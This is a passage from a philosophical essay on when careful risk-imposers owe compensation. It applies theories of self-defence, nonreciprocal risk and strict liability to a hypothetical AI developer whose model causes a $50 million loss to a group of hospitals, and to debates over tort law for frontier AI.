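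Some compensation doesn't prevent any harm, so Steel offers an example of offsetting a harm while it is still going on. Bert could have an equally good career as a concert pianist or a squash player. Anja attacks him and ruins his left hand, which ends his career as a pianist. Her attack also alerts a second attacker, who injures his right hand, and Bert can save that hand only by driving over Anja's arm to reach the hospital. Steel thinks he may do so. Saving the right hand doesn't repair the left, but it gives Bert a squash career in place of the career Anja ended. Readers may be less sure than Steel, partly because Anja has to suffer for an injury that someone else inflicted. Karhu's example with the legs makes the same point more clearly.

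Another of Steel's cases compares bodily harm with bodily harm instead of with money. Andy injures Bill's leg in a car accident that is Andy's fault, and Bill will lose the use of it unless he reaches hospital within the hour. Nobody else can take him, and Andy can free himself from the wreckage only by breaking his own leg. Steel thinks Andy must break it, just as Bill could have broken Andy's leg to prevent the injury. So when the stakes are the same, what someone must bear to repair an injury seems to match what they could be made to bear to prevent it. Courts normally take only money because taking more would be unnecessary.

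Steel therefore agrees with Karhu about what grounds liability, without claiming that the most a person can be made to bear must be the same before and after the harm. That is probably the safer position, because some differences between force and payment are hard to explain away.

One difference is that compensation uses the liable person's resources, whereas most self-defence only stops him. Bazargan thinks this matters a great deal when the resource is someone's body. A defender might be allowed to poison an attacker in a way that destroys his liver, if nothing else would stop him, but a surgeon may not transplant an attacker's liver into the victim afterwards. Even someone who wrongfully destroys another person's kidney isn't liable to have his own taken to replace it. These cases are awkward for Karhu's symmetry between defence and compensation, because the attacker could suffer the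 same harm from either. Karhu could reply that other things aren't equal, because there is a rule against using people's bodies, but the symmetry would then have an exception where the stakes are highest.

The exception doesn't protect a person's money. Steel, in *Culpability and Compensation*, doubts that the special rules against using a person extend to property whose loss doesn't affect his body. The injured person also isn't profiting from the payer's existence, because she is only trying to get back to where she would have been if he had never acted. So a developer that pays for the damage its model did is not being used the way someone is when a surgeon takes his organs.

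Liability to pay also differs from liability to force because many people can share the cost of an injury. If someone deliberately rolls a boulder at another person, somebody will inevitably suffer. But if the boulder has already crushed a leg and a replacement costs £10,000, a million people could pay for it by giving a penny each. Steel answers that this doesn't help the wrongdoer unless somebody organises the collection. Suppose a man has wrongfully put a swimmer at risk of drowning. A lifeguard could easily arrange a human chain to reach her but won't, so she can save herself only by harming the man. She may still do so, because the lifeguard's failure gives the man a complaint against the lifeguard, not against her.

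Steel is less certain about cases where the victim has another remedy. Suppose someone is about to break your leg through no fault of his own, and you can stop him only by damaging his leg, but you have a potion that would fully heal yours almost at once. It seems that you may then do him only very slight harm. If the same limit applies to compensation, a victim whose own insurer pays promptly would have a weaker claim against a careful injurer. But courts let a victim recover from a wrongdoer even when she is insured. Steel defends this on the ground that she can insist that the person who caused the injustice put it right. This defence is more convincing when that person was at fault.

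Steel thinks the ordinary limits on defence also mostly explain why courts may do things that private people may not. A person who seizes what she believes a company owes her is more likely than a judge to get the facts wrong, and more likely to cause disorder that hurts others. So private enforcement can be unnecessary or disproportionate where a court order is neither. But a court might have less reason to enforce a patient's claim than the patient has to press it, if fear of damages awards made doctors practise worse medicine.

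The law need not enforce compensation in every case where morality permits it. The early eighteenth-century jurist Christian Thomasius asked why someone who may injure an insane attacker in self-defence may not also take compensation from the attacker's property afterwards. Steel finds the argument strong but thinks a humane state could still compensate the victim itself, to protect people from catastrophic liability for harms they had no reasonable chance to avoid. A frontier AI developer would have trouble claiming that protection, because it could have decided not to train the model.

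### Scaling the debt to responsibility

So far the limit on payment has depended on how great the cost is compared with the good it does. Bazargan (2014), in *Killing Minimally Responsible Threats*, adds a limit that depends on how responsible the payer is. A person is liable to no more than the unjust harm she threatens multiplied by her degree of moral responsibility for it:

maximum liability = harm × degree of responsibility

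Responsibility runs from 0, for someone thrown by a tornado, to 1, for someone fully culpable. For illustration, Bazargan puts careful risk-takers between 0.05 and 0.1. The careful driver is then liable to roughly as much harm as if she had deliberately tried to break the pedestrian's wrist, so she is not liable to be killed. But a large enough threatened harm can make up for slight responsibility. If a careful haulier's cargo is about to explode and kill 20 people, multiplying 20 deaths by 0.05 gives one death, and Bazargan accepts that the haulier is liable to lethal force.

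Bazargan holds that the pedestrian may still kill the driver, but any harm beyond what the driver is liable to must be justified as the lesser evil, which is hard to do when one life is weighed against another. Bazargan's solution is to give the excess harm less weight when it falls on the more responsible party, since it would be doubly unfair for the pedestrian to suffer while the person who created the danger escapes. Killing the driver still infringes her rights, and somebody owes her estate compensation for the excess. This also deals with the case of the three careful drivers, because each death adds another infringement, until killing them is no longer the lesser evil.

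Bazargan notes that the account has significant implications for compensation in tort law. To see how large they could be, suppose a developer releases a model with due care, but a fault that nobody could have been expected to find shuts down a hospital group's computers and causes a $50 million loss. Suppose also that the developer's responsibility is 0.2, which is generous to the hospitals by Bazargan's illustrative figures.

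- The developer is liable to 0.2 × $50 million = $10 million.
- That leaves $50 million − $10 million = $40 million that it is not liable to pay.

The hospitals are not responsible for the loss, but they would bear four-fifths of it unless someone else paid. Full compensation would require the developer to pay the whole $50 million, so on this reading the two principles conflict.

The conflict is a little less sharp than the arithmetic suggests. Bazargan allows that a fully culpable person may be liable to more harm than she threatens, and at one point supposes that full culpability makes someone liable to ten times as much as if she had caused the same harm without culpability. On that assumption the careful driver, at 5 per cent responsibility, is liable to half the harm of death. Applying a multiplier of five or more to the developer's $10 million share could make it liable for the full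 $50 million. But a multiplier is easier to defend for an attacker who won't stop than for a company that is paying compensation, because taking $50 million from a company whose share is $10 million looks more like a penalty than like repair.

It is also unclear what the 0.2 should be measured against. If only the developer and the hospitals could be made to pay, the developer has all the responsibility that anyone has, so dividing the cost by relative responsibility would make it pay everything. Bazargan measures responsibility absolutely, so the remaining 80 per cent belongs to nobody. That makes sense for deciding whether to kill someone, because a small degree of responsibility shouldn't have drastic consequences, but it makes less sense for modest debts. If the fence in Frowe's example cost $500 to repair, few neighbours would be satisfied with $100 from a driver who was 20 per cent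 responsible. Perhaps the driver owes the other $400 for some reason besides responsibility, or perhaps the formula doesn't suit monetary debts.

If either the developer or the hospitals must bear the remaining $40 million, Bazargan's reasoning supports making the developer pay it as the lesser evil. But a public or industry fund would be better than either. Where no such fund exists, the lifeguard example suggests that the hospitals shouldn't have to wait for one. The developer could pay them in full and have a claim against the public for the excess.

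If developing the model was impermissible even with due care, the developer's responsibility rises towards 1 and the uncovered amount shrinks. At a responsibility of 0.9, the developer owes $45 million, which leaves $5 million uncovered.

### Full compensation at any cost

Karhu also rejects the view that people who cause harm must always make it good in full, but his reason concerns proportionality rather than degrees of responsibility. If you broke someone's mailbox through your own fault and could pay for the repair only by selling a kidney, hardly anyone would think you had to sell it. The loss to you would be out of all proportion to the good it would do.

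Some philosophers would say that you do owe the full repair but that other people should compensate you for your bad luck. Karhu answers that your debt can't depend on whether they do. If someone steals your car, you still have to return a car you stole from someone else. So this view implies that you must sell your kidney even if nobody reimburses you.

On the other hand, excusing payment whenever it costs the payer more than the victim receives would be too lenient. If you have wrongfully done $1,000 of damage and the bank charges $100 to send the money, you should pay $1,100. Karhu uses judgements about self-defence to find a limit somewhere between these extremes. He adds that, as in self-defence, the limit may depend on how culpable the payer is.

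What you owe also depends on what other compensation you could offer. If the only way you can compensate your victim is to give up 40 units of your own wellbeing to restore 10 of theirs, Karhu thinks you are probably liable to give up the 40. But if you could restore 9 units by giving up 10, you may be entitled to stop there, because restoring the last unit would mean giving up another 30. Self-defence works the same way. If you could stop an attacker by breaking his toe but would sprain a finger, you may not break his leg to avoid the sprain.

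Repairs after an AI accident could easily follow this pattern. A developer might be able to restore nine-tenths of a hospital's lost records for $10 million and the last tenth for another $30 million. It could reasonably restore the first nine-tenths and pay the value of the rest in cash.

Paying money seldom raises Karhu's problem. In the $50 million example, every dollar the developer loses is a dollar the hospitals receive, and injured people usually need it more than shareholders do. A rich company therefore can't use the kidney case to justify paying only $10 million. If it has a good argument for paying less than the full loss, that argument has to be the one from slight responsibility.

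A payment that would ruin the payer raises a separate problem, even if it is no larger than the victim's loss. Karhu suggests that what someone can be liable to give up depends partly on how badly off it would leave her, so a person who could compensate her victim in full might be allowed to stop short of destitution. A company has no wellbeing to lose, and its shareholders can usually lose no more than they invested. But if a judgment closes the business, employees lose their jobs and customers lose a service they rely on, and most of them had no part in the decision to release the model. Their losses are a reason to let the company pay over time or to find part of the money elsewhere, but they don't reduce what the hospitals have lost.

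## What could make a careful risk-imposer owe payment

Bazargan's formula left $40 million of the hospitals' $50 million loss uncovered, because the developer was only slightly responsible for it. If the developer owes the whole sum, it must owe it for some further reason.

A careful developer might owe the hospitals payment because it caused their loss, because it chose a risky line of work, because it exposed them to far more danger than they exposed it to, or because it stood to profit and could have held back. To compare these reasons, suppose the developer has plenty of money, its founders could have built something safer, and it sells access to its model at a profit. The hospitals never bought access, and nobody asked them whether they accepted the risk.

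### Separating permission from payment

A state has to decide which risky activities to allow, and with what precautions. It also has to decide who bears the losses they cause. Fried (2012), in *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, complains that many theorists treat these as one decision. Negligence law encourages the mistake, because a court that finds a driver careless normally orders him to pay. Theorists who study tort law in isolation then explain when injurers should pay and think they have also explained which risks people may take. Fried doubts that anyone has a workable method for deciding which risks to allow that doesn't amount to adding up costs and benefits.

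She also objects to treating the imposition of a risk and the infliction of a harm as different kinds of conduct. Releasing a model is a single act, which people describe beforehand as creating a risk and, if the hospitals' computers fail, as causing harm. It makes no sense to approve the release on the evidence and then condemn it because it turned out badly. A rule against doing whatever will turn out to cause harm is no use to someone who has to act before knowing the outcome.

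The best reply relies on Fried's own concession that there is no paradox if a "duty not to injure" just means a duty to pay for the injuries one causes. That is a form of strict liability, which she sums up as "you broke it; you fix it". A company can be right to release its model and still owe money later, as the hiker did for the furniture he burned, because requiring payment only settles who bears the loss.

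Paying for a risk also differs from paying for a harm, even if the conduct is the same. *Is the Risk–Liability Theory* describes a woman exposed to radiation who might have accepted some compensation beforehand for a small risk of dying, although nothing could compensate her for death.

But this reply doesn't explain why one careful company should pay when an equally careful competitor has better luck and pays nothing. Fried also warns that people who look only at tort law tend to forget that private or social insurance could compensate the victim instead. So a good ground for payment has to explain why this company should bear the loss rather than the hospitals or a public fund.

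### Causing the harm

The simplest explanation is that the company caused the damage and so should repair it. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré held that people have "outcome responsibility" for what their voluntary actions bring about, whether or not they were at fault, because those outcomes help to make them who they are. On this view the developer is responsible for the harm it causes, but so is Thomson's homeowner, who kills his neighbour by switching on the hall light.

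Honoré didn't think outcome responsibility was enough to create a debt. Burri quotes his remark that when harm results from conduct that isn't "socially undesirable", an apology "will often be enough". Simons (2024) allows that ordinary morality might ask someone who faultlessly harms another person to apologise and also take modest steps to compensate her, but says the law has good reason not to demand full damages every time. Legal rules must be public, clear and consistent, and the state must respect limits on coercion that don't apply to private moral demands.

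Adam Slavny's book *Wrongs, Harms, and Compensation* (2023) tries to give causation a larger role, as Fornaroli explains in the review *Making Up for What?*. Many writers on self-defence think that a person who threatens someone through no choice of his own must bear a greater burden to reduce the harm than a bystander must. Slavny argues that if the person hasn't borne that burden beforehand, he must bear it afterwards as compensation, up to the same limit. This resembles Karhu's view that the limits on defence and compensation match.

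Fornaroli suspects that such a person usually has to act only because he is best placed to help. Suppose a bystander could prevent twice as much of the harm with a slightly greater sacrifice than the person who poses the threat. Fornaroli thinks the bystander may be the one who ought to step in. If so, causing the harm has no special weight of its own. The example is more convincing about who should act than about who should pay. If the bystander ruins his coat stopping a careful driver's runaway car, it seems natural for him to ask the driver to pay for it. But that may be because the driver chose to drive, in which case choice matters as well as causation.

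An apology would do the hospitals little good. Honoré's remark fits an isolated accident between neighbours better than a business that keeps releasing models and earning money from them. Still, if causation were the hospitals' only grounds for a claim, they would have a decent claim to an apology and some help, but a weak claim to $50 million.

### Choosing the risk

Otsuka compared the careful driver to a gambler who has lost his bet. Burri thinks this comparison leaves out the terms of the bet. Roulette has rules that determine who loses what, but choosing to drive does not by itself determine what the driver stands to lose.

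She imagines a society choosing between two rules. Under one, drivers bear all the costs of driving. Under the other, the costs of careful driving stay with whoever suffers them. Everyone has equally good opportunities either way and knows which rule is in force. The choice of rule makes either driving or walking slightly less attractive. Someone who believes people should live with the results of their choices has no reason to prefer either rule, because under the second rule a pedestrian goes out knowing he will bear the cost of an accident caused by a careful driver.

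Burri argues that the second rule permits drivers only to drive with due care, not to hurt people without their consent. Careful driving will still sometimes cause accidents, and under any rule a society has to decide who bears their cost. This seems right, and it means that a developer's choice to do risky work can't by itself settle what the developer should pay.

On Burri's view, choice supports making people bear the harm from the risks they impose only if five conditions hold:

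1. Everyone has substantively equal opportunities.
2. People could reasonably have avoided taking the gamble.
3. Everyone knows that those who impose risks must absorb any unjustified harm that results.
4. There are moral reasons for this rule besides the value of holding people responsible.
5. People differ in the risks they take, so that they aren't all simply imposing similar risks on one another.

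She states these conditions for defensive harm and thinks they don't generally hold in the actual world. Applying them to payment is an inference, but a fairly safe one, since the argument about the two rules works just as well when the cost is money. It may even be reasonable to apply them less strictly to payment, because a court can return money it took unfairly.

**Equal opportunity.** Burri supposes that the driver has a disability that makes walking painful. The driver dislikes driving because it is dangerous, but without a car she would be much worse off than the healthy pedestrian. It seems unjust to charge her for a risk she would gladly have avoided. No real society gives everyone equal opportunities, so strictly speaking the condition fails for the AI company too. But the people behind a well-funded company usually have more opportunities than those it endangers. Burri accepts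 that moving a loss to the better-off party can then be fairer, mainly because it evens out their opportunities. So inequality doesn't excuse this company from paying, but the company's choice isn't what justifies charging it.

**Avoidability.** Burri counts an alternative to a permissible activity as reasonable if it doesn't offer significantly worse opportunities for welfare. People who can train a frontier model could train a less dangerous one, or write other software, and live very comfortably. But taken literally, her definition makes the most profitable risks the hardest to avoid, because if frontier AI might make its founders enormously rich, every safer job is significantly worse for them. The disabled driver's case suggests a better test, whether the alternatives would leave someone badly off compared with other people. By that test the company could easily have avoided the risk.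 It doesn't matter that a competitor might have trained a similar model, because this company could still have done something else. If frontier development is impermissible, the problem with Burri's definition doesn't arise, because the company can't then complain that safer work pays less.

Another weakness of the comparison with gambling is that it is least convincing for the worst disasters. Burri describes a gamble as a choice to which the agent can attach at least rough probabilities. A company might manage that for software failures, which are common, but not for an engineered pandemic. This does little to excuse the company from payment, because the people it exposes know even less about the odds.

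Where the law requires proof of negligence, a careful company can expect not to pay for accidents. If a legislature then made it pay for harm its model had already done, the company would be held to a rule it didn't know about when it took the risk. A law announced in advance lets the company raise its prices, buy insurance or decide not to release the model. This is a good reason to prefer prospective burdens to retroactive ones.

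The charge could cover a model released before the law took effect if the company keeps running it on its own servers, because the company is choosing to do so under the new rule. But if the company published the model's weights (the numbers produced by training, which are needed to run the model) before the law passed, it can't recall every copy. Charging it for what those copies do later would be much closer to a retroactive burden.

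The hospitals also need notice if they are to bear the loss from careful AI development, so that they can buy insurance or protect their records in time. A company therefore can't use public ignorance of the rule as an argument for leaving the loss with the victims.

Burri mentions an economic argument that people who take risks for their own ends will tend to take about as much risk as is good for society if they have to bear the full cost. She sees a drawback to using defensive force for this purpose, since people might arm themselves against each other's risky activities and leave everyone worse off. The economic argument is stronger for payment because people can claim damages without arming themselves.

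Burri adds that reasons of this kind might justify holding risk-imposers accountable even in an unequal society, but that the justification would then be those reasons and not the value of holding people to their choices. So a company that chose its work freely and knew the rule has little ground to complain when the rule applies to it, but someone still has to justify having that rule rather than a different one.

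**Differences in risk.** Suppose everyone in a society drives about equally often. The pedestrian can hardly blame the driver for choosing to drive, since he drives about as much as she does and she was merely unlucky tonight. Burri compares them to two investors who research the market equally carefully and buy shares, after which one profits and the other loses. This comparison doesn't fit the hospitals and the developer, because the hospitals don't train frontier models.

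### Imposing more risk than one faces

Some theorists consider this difference in risk the main reason for payment. Fletcher (1972), in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, argues that victims are entitled to compensation for injuries from *nonreciprocal* risks, which are greater in degree than, and different in order from, those the victim imposes on the injurer. If a plane crashes onto a house, the plane's pilot or owner is strictly liable, because homeowners pose no danger to aircraft. If two planes collide in the air, each endangered the other about equally, so a side seeking compensation has to show that the other was negligent.

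Fletcher uses the same idea to explain why people have to pay for damage done by their wild animals, even if they took care, but not for damage done by a pet they had no reason to think dangerous. Most households contain pets, children or visitors that pose small risks to the neighbours, and these risks roughly cancel out. Hardly anyone keeps a tiger, so someone who does imposes a risk that the neighbours don't impose in return. Blasting, fumigating and crop dusting also create risks beyond those that neighbours ordinarily impose on each other.

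George Fletcher's main example is *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case from the 1860s. Rylands had a reservoir built on his land, and the water broke through an old mine shaft and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The law didn't hold him responsible for the negligence of his independent contractors, but the courts still made him pay. George Fletcher argues that Rylands had brought a new kind of danger into coal-mining country. In textile country, where many people had mills, dams and reservoirs, he thinks Rylands should not have had to pay, because neighbours would have exposed each other to the same risk. He says much the same about the ship that damaged Vincent's dock. If two sailors had tied their ships to the same buoy in a storm, neither would have owed the other for scrapes between the ships.

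This rests on the moral idea that everyone has a right to roughly the same security from risk. Compensation makes up for the security a victim lost, but her right to that security doesn't entitle her to stop the activity, which society may need. Fletcher describes this as "taxing, but not prohibiting, socially useful activities". This largely avoids Fried's complaint, because Fletcher is explaining who should pay, not which activities to permit.

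The hospitals have a strong claim on this view, because the developer can shut down their computers and the hospitals pose no comparable danger to it. Fletcher doesn't reduce what an injurer owes for having taken care, so the company would owe the full $50 million. A rival frontier developer would have a weaker claim if the same model damaged its systems. Like the two pilots, the companies may expose each other to similar risks, so the rival might have to prove negligence.

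The company probably has no excuse, even though nobody could have been expected to find the fault. Fletcher accepts two kinds of excuse, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. He illustrates the first with a cab driver who jumped from his moving cab to escape a gunman, and the second with a Utah case in which blasting frightened the mother mink on a nearby farm into killing 230 of their young. The court dismissed the farmer's claim because nobody would have anticipated that. But people who do blasting usually know the ordinary dangers of their work. Likewise, the company didn't know about this fault, but it did know that an AI system might disrupt other people's computers. It might be excused for an injury as strange as the one on the mink farm.

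Fletcher thinks the victim has lost her fair share of security even when the risk-imposer's excuse succeeds, and he suggests that she might have a claim to priority in a public insurance scheme.

His principle depends heavily on how one describes the risks. He admits that it is hard to say whether one person's car offsets another's bicycle, or whether playing baseball in the street offsets hunting quail in the woods. A hospital group with poorly protected computers also exposes other people to some danger, since criminals may use its network to attack them. A frontier developer could call both this risk and its own "computer risks" and claim that they cancel out. That argument is poor because the developer's model might do damage on a much larger scale, though it would be a better argument for an ordinary software firm.

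Slavny (2014), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, considers whether fairness, standing or causation could explain why nonreciprocal risk should matter, and finds no compelling rationale for the principle. He argues that two considerations override nonreciprocity: how far each party could have avoided the risk, and who benefits from the risky activity. Suppose a volunteer helicopter crew is searching for a lost farmer when a part falls off the helicopter and goes through the roof of his barn. The farmer posed no danger to the crew, so the risk was nonreciprocal, but it would be strange if the crew had to buy him a new roof when they were flying for his sake.

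### Profit and the cost of avoiding harm

Slavny developed these two considerations into principles in his 2023 book. According to Fornaroli, the Benefit Principle makes a party bear costs in proportion to how much it gains from the risky activity. The Avoidance Principle puts them on the party that could have avoided the risk more cheaply. Slavny combines the two, holding that fairness requires the main beneficiary to pay compensation if it could also have avoided the harm most cheaply. Economists often favour charging the cheapest avoider because it encourages sensible precautions, whereas Slavny argues that it is unfair for someone to disregard a risk she could have avoided at reasonable cost and leave others to bear the consequences.

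When the two principles agree, the company owes the hospitals the full loss. It earned money from the model and the hospitals didn't. It may also have been able to prevent the failure by releasing the model gradually, while the hospitals had no practical defence. The volunteers in the helicopter owe nothing because only the farmer stood to benefit.

But the principles can conflict. Suppose the company could have prevented the failure only by delaying the release, which would have cost it $30 million in sales, while the hospitals could have avoided their losses by spending $1 million on offline backups. The company is then the main beneficiary but the hospitals are the cheapest avoiders, so the combined rule makes no one pay. Higher profits also increase the company's benefit but make delay more expensive, so they count both for and against making it pay.

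A more sensible question is what each side could reasonably have been expected to do. Hospitals should keep backups anyway, so perhaps they should bear any part of the loss that ordinary backups would have prevented. But we can hardly expect them to prepare for every new failure an AI system might cause. If a model helps someone release an engineered disease, most victims will have had no easy way to protect themselves, so both principles probably favour making the developer pay.

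The company might deny that it is the main beneficiary. If its customers save ten dollars for every dollar it earns, they as a group gain much more than it does. But no single customer gains as much as the company or could have fixed the model, and the company can pass some of the cost on to its customers through its prices. *Elmore v. American Motors* was a California case about whether a carmaker has to pay bystanders injured because of a defect in its car. Fletcher thought the underlying issue was whether motorists should pay more for their cars so that injured pedestrians could be compensated. Making an AI company pay raises a similar issue about its customers.

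The argument so far hasn't depended on the company's wealth. Fornaroli asks why Slavny doesn't add a principle that whoever is most able to pay should compensate the victim. He also asks why, if fairness is the concern, only the injurer, the victim and whoever benefited should be candidates to bear the loss. Fletcher, by contrast, thinks liability should depend on what people have done, not on who they are, and would leave redistribution to the tax system.

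Fletcher's position is more plausible for damages. A rich oil company could also afford to pay the hospitals, but nobody thinks it owes them anything. Fornaroli's questions are more relevant when the party that owes damages can't pay. Then there is a good case for asking other people to contribute through a public fund, since otherwise the victim bears the loss.

### When the public benefits too

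A developer could reply that if its models speed up medical research and make services cheaper, everyone gains, including the hospitals and their patients. Perhaps the public should therefore accept some uncompensated accidents, as people do with driving.

American tort law provides some support for this. Stein (2017) argues that it treats private and public benefits differently. When an activity mainly benefits the person doing it, the law relies on reciprocity and equality, and may protect the victim even if the activity is worth more than her safety. When the benefit is public, the law compares costs and benefits, and people don't have to pay if their activity does more good than its expected harm and further precautions would be too expensive. If AI's benefits count as public in this sense, a careful developer could escape liability for the hospitals' loss.

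But the company in this example sells its model for profit. The public may benefit too, as it does from most useful products, but if that were enough to make the benefit public, hardly any business would count as producing a private benefit. A company that gave hospitals a free tool for detecting disease would have a better claim to this treatment, at least for accidents with that tool.

A more serious problem with the reply is that a real public benefit may make the release worth the risk without justifying the hospitals' large share of the cost. They get the same cheaper services as everyone else but also lose $50 million. Steel describes how Gregory Keating, in his book on tort law, *Reasonableness and Risk*, justifies some duties to compensate by the fairness of matching burdens to benefits across a group of people. If everyone benefits from AI, this principle supports having everyone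 contribute a little rather than having one group of hospitals bear the loss.

Keating also rejects the idea that harms can simply be weighed against benefits. *Varieties of Consequentialism and Deontology in Theories of Tort Law* reports his view that that idea conflicts with both law and ordinary morality, but expresses reservations about how he distinguishes harms from benefits. The case for compensating the hospitals doesn't depend on settling that dispute, because even if harms and benefits count equally, a small gain for each of millions of people doesn't repair the hospitals' computers.

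If paying compensation would force a valuable company to close, Fletcher thinks the just response is to subsidise the company or compensate its victims from public funds, not to deny them compensation. So a large public benefit may be a reason for taxpayers to help an AI developer pay, but it is a poor reason to leave the hospitals uncompensated.

The reply is stronger against people who chose to use the model. *Robust Rationales, Slender Doctrines* (2009) describes an exception to strict liability in American law when the injured person approached a dangerous animal or an abnormally dangerous activity to get some benefit from it. The exception applies to a visitor who enters a tiger's enclosure to photograph it, but not to a neighbour whom the escaped tiger attacks. Likewise, a bank that installs an AI system to save money has sought a benefit and can negotiate with the developer over who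 will pay if the system fails. The hospitals had no chance to negotiate, and neither does a patient whose doctor uses an AI system without telling her, even if she benefits from it.

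## Compensation after an AI system has caused harm

The hospitals have a good moral claim against the developer whose model shut down their computers, but they would still need a legal one. They would have to show that their loss is of a kind courts compensate, that the developer caused it, and that the developer failed to meet the relevant standard of liability. They would also have to put a figure on the damage, and the defendant would have to be able to pay it.

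| Step | Negligence | Strict liability | Where a careful developer could escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | A kind of harm that courts compensate | The same, and usually a harm typical of the dangerous activity or product | The victim lost only money, time or peace of mind |
| Causal link | The developer's carelessness led to the loss | The activity, or a defect in the product, led to the loss | Nobody can trace the loss to its model |
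| Standard | Proof of too little care | No proof of carelessness, though product liability requires a defect | Under negligence, almost always |
| Damages | Enough to make good the loss | The same | The victim's own carelessness added to the loss |
| Payer | Whoever was careless | Whoever ran the activity or made the product | The company has too little money |

### The loss and its cause

Liability doesn't cover every harm that an AI developer contributes to. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that liability should be the main way of governing frontier AI, but he accepts that nobody could sue over election interference or the spread of misinformation, and that some causal chains are too long to support a claim. For example, if Meta publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, a leading laboratory might respond by rushing out something dangerous. The people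 it injures can't sue Meta, even though Meta's release made their injuries more likely.

The hospitals' loss is more direct, but could still be hard to recover. American courts often refuse to make defendants compensate strangers for purely financial losses, and strict liability for dangerous activities developed mainly around physical harm. The family of a patient who died during the shutdown would probably have an easier claim than a hospital that lost a week's income.

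Strict liability makes causation easier for the hospitals to prove, even against a careless developer. If the developer skipped a safety test that would not have revealed the fault, a negligence claim based on the skipped test fails because skipping it did not cause the loss. Under strict liability for a dangerous activity, the hospitals need only show that the model caused their loss.

A developer might also argue that an AI agent acting on its own, rather than the company, caused the harm. California has not allowed this defence since 1 January 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) quotes section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, which bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that it "autonomously caused the harm". The section does not impose strict liability, so the hospitals would still have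 to prove the rest of their case, including carelessness if they sued in negligence.

### What a negligence court doesn't ask

Weil thinks negligence law misses the most important decision a developer makes. If a driver runs someone over in an SUV, the court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, not whether the driver needed such a large car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Likewise, a court would ask whether a developer ran the usual safety tests on its model, but probably not whether it should have trained or released the model at all. An ordinary negligence court would therefore rarely consider whether the good a particular act might do justifies its risk, as Frowe requires.

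In Weil's example, a developer does all the standard testing, but someone then bypasses the model's safeguards and uses it to run a huge internet scam. He thinks the developer would probably not be liable, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. The victims would have to identify an established precaution that the developer neglected and prove that it would have prevented their losses.

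Weil's solution is to treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity. American law already treats blasting and keeping wild animals this way, so a tiger's owner has to pay for a bite however careful he was. Weil describes such activities as uncommon and says they can create large risks even when people are careful. Whoever carries them on has to pay for foreseeable harm that arises from what makes them dangerous.

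The comparison works fairly well for training a frontier model, because only a handful of companies do it. It works less well for using one, since millions of people use chatbots every day and an activity that common is hard to call abnormal. The limit to characteristic dangers resembles Burri's requirement that the harm come from a danger the duties of care exist to control. An agent that escapes and attacks other people's computers is quite like an escaped tiger, but a chatbot that gives someone bad tax advice is not. The hospitals' claim probably falls within this limit, because disrupting computers is one of the harms people fear from advanced AI.

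In its 2024 comments on a California bill, Anthropic proposed a narrower rule, under which a developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety plan fell short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. A developer whose plan met best practice would owe nothing. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so following best practice may not protect anyone. This is a good reason not to treat following best practice as proof that a release was safe, though it doesn't by itself show who should pay.

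State governments have begun to plead strict liability against AI companies. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida's complaint, filed on 1 June 2026, includes strict liability alongside negligence and public nuisance. But Florida also accuses OpenAI of hiding serious risks, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, so a victory for the state might do little to show whether a careful and honest company would be liable.

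### Should tort law only fill the gaps?

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung give tort law a smaller role. They think it should mostly be a "gap-filler" until legislators set up meaningful regulation, according to *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024). They doubt that it can deal with very large harms. They also worry that courts will develop the law too slowly to keep up with AI, and that some developers will misjudge the risk and press ahead regardless of the liability they could face.

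Weil replies that regulators know less than the companies about the technology and can require only precautions that somebody has already thought of. A company that expects to pay for every accident has a reason to look for new ones. He also thinks strict liability is easier for courts to apply, because they don't have to decide what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. That advantage is larger if Kierans and colleagues are right that many laboratories disclose too little about their safety work, since outsiders can seldom prove carelessness without seeing what a company did.

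Weil largely agrees with his critics about speed. He wants legislatures to announce strict liability in advance instead of waiting for judges to invent it, which would also give developers the notice that fairness requires. He would add punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to catastrophe, to address disasters too large for any company to pay for.

Both sides are mainly arguing about how to prevent harm, whereas the hospitals' problem is compensation. Even if regulation prevents accidents better than lawsuits do, it won't repay victims of the accidents that still happen. So one can accept the case for putting regulation first and still want strict liability, or a public fund, to cover what regulation fails to prevent. The difference between prevention and compensation matters in the two sides' disagreement over a 1957 American law on nuclear power. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan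 and Anderljung suggest the law as a possible model for AI, since it limits operators' liability but makes them insure up to the limit. Weil answers that this makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate people, which is hardly an objection when the question is what victims are owed.

### Does strict liability deter useful work?

The three critics also worry that strict liability would hold back innovation. Weil replies that strict liability puts a price on risk and discourages only projects whose risks exceed their expected benefits. Fletcher similarly described compensation as a way of taxing useful activities without prohibiting them.

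This reply is too quick, because a developer normally collects only part of the benefit its model creates. Suppose a model would produce $100 million of benefits, with $30 million going to the developer as profit and the rest going to its customers. Suppose also that, even with every reasonable precaution, the expected cost to outsiders from accidents is $50 million.

- For society as a whole, releasing the model is worth $100 million − $50 million = $50 million.
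- Under negligence, a careful developer pays nothing for accidents, so it expects to gain $30 million.
- Under strict liability, the developer expects $30 million − $50 million = −$20 million.

A developer that can't change its prices will withhold the model under strict liability, even though releasing it would do more good than harm. So the objection is correct about some projects. But under negligence, the release goes ahead only because outsiders bear $50 million in accident losses without compensation.

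Weil would instead reward the benefits directly, through grants, tax credits or prizes. In the example, a subsidy of a little over $20 million would make the release worthwhile and leave the victims with full compensation. Higher prices could have the same effect, since the customers gain $70 million and could give up $20 million of it. Either way, the people who benefit help to pay for the accidents, which is easier to defend than making the people the model hurts subsidize it.

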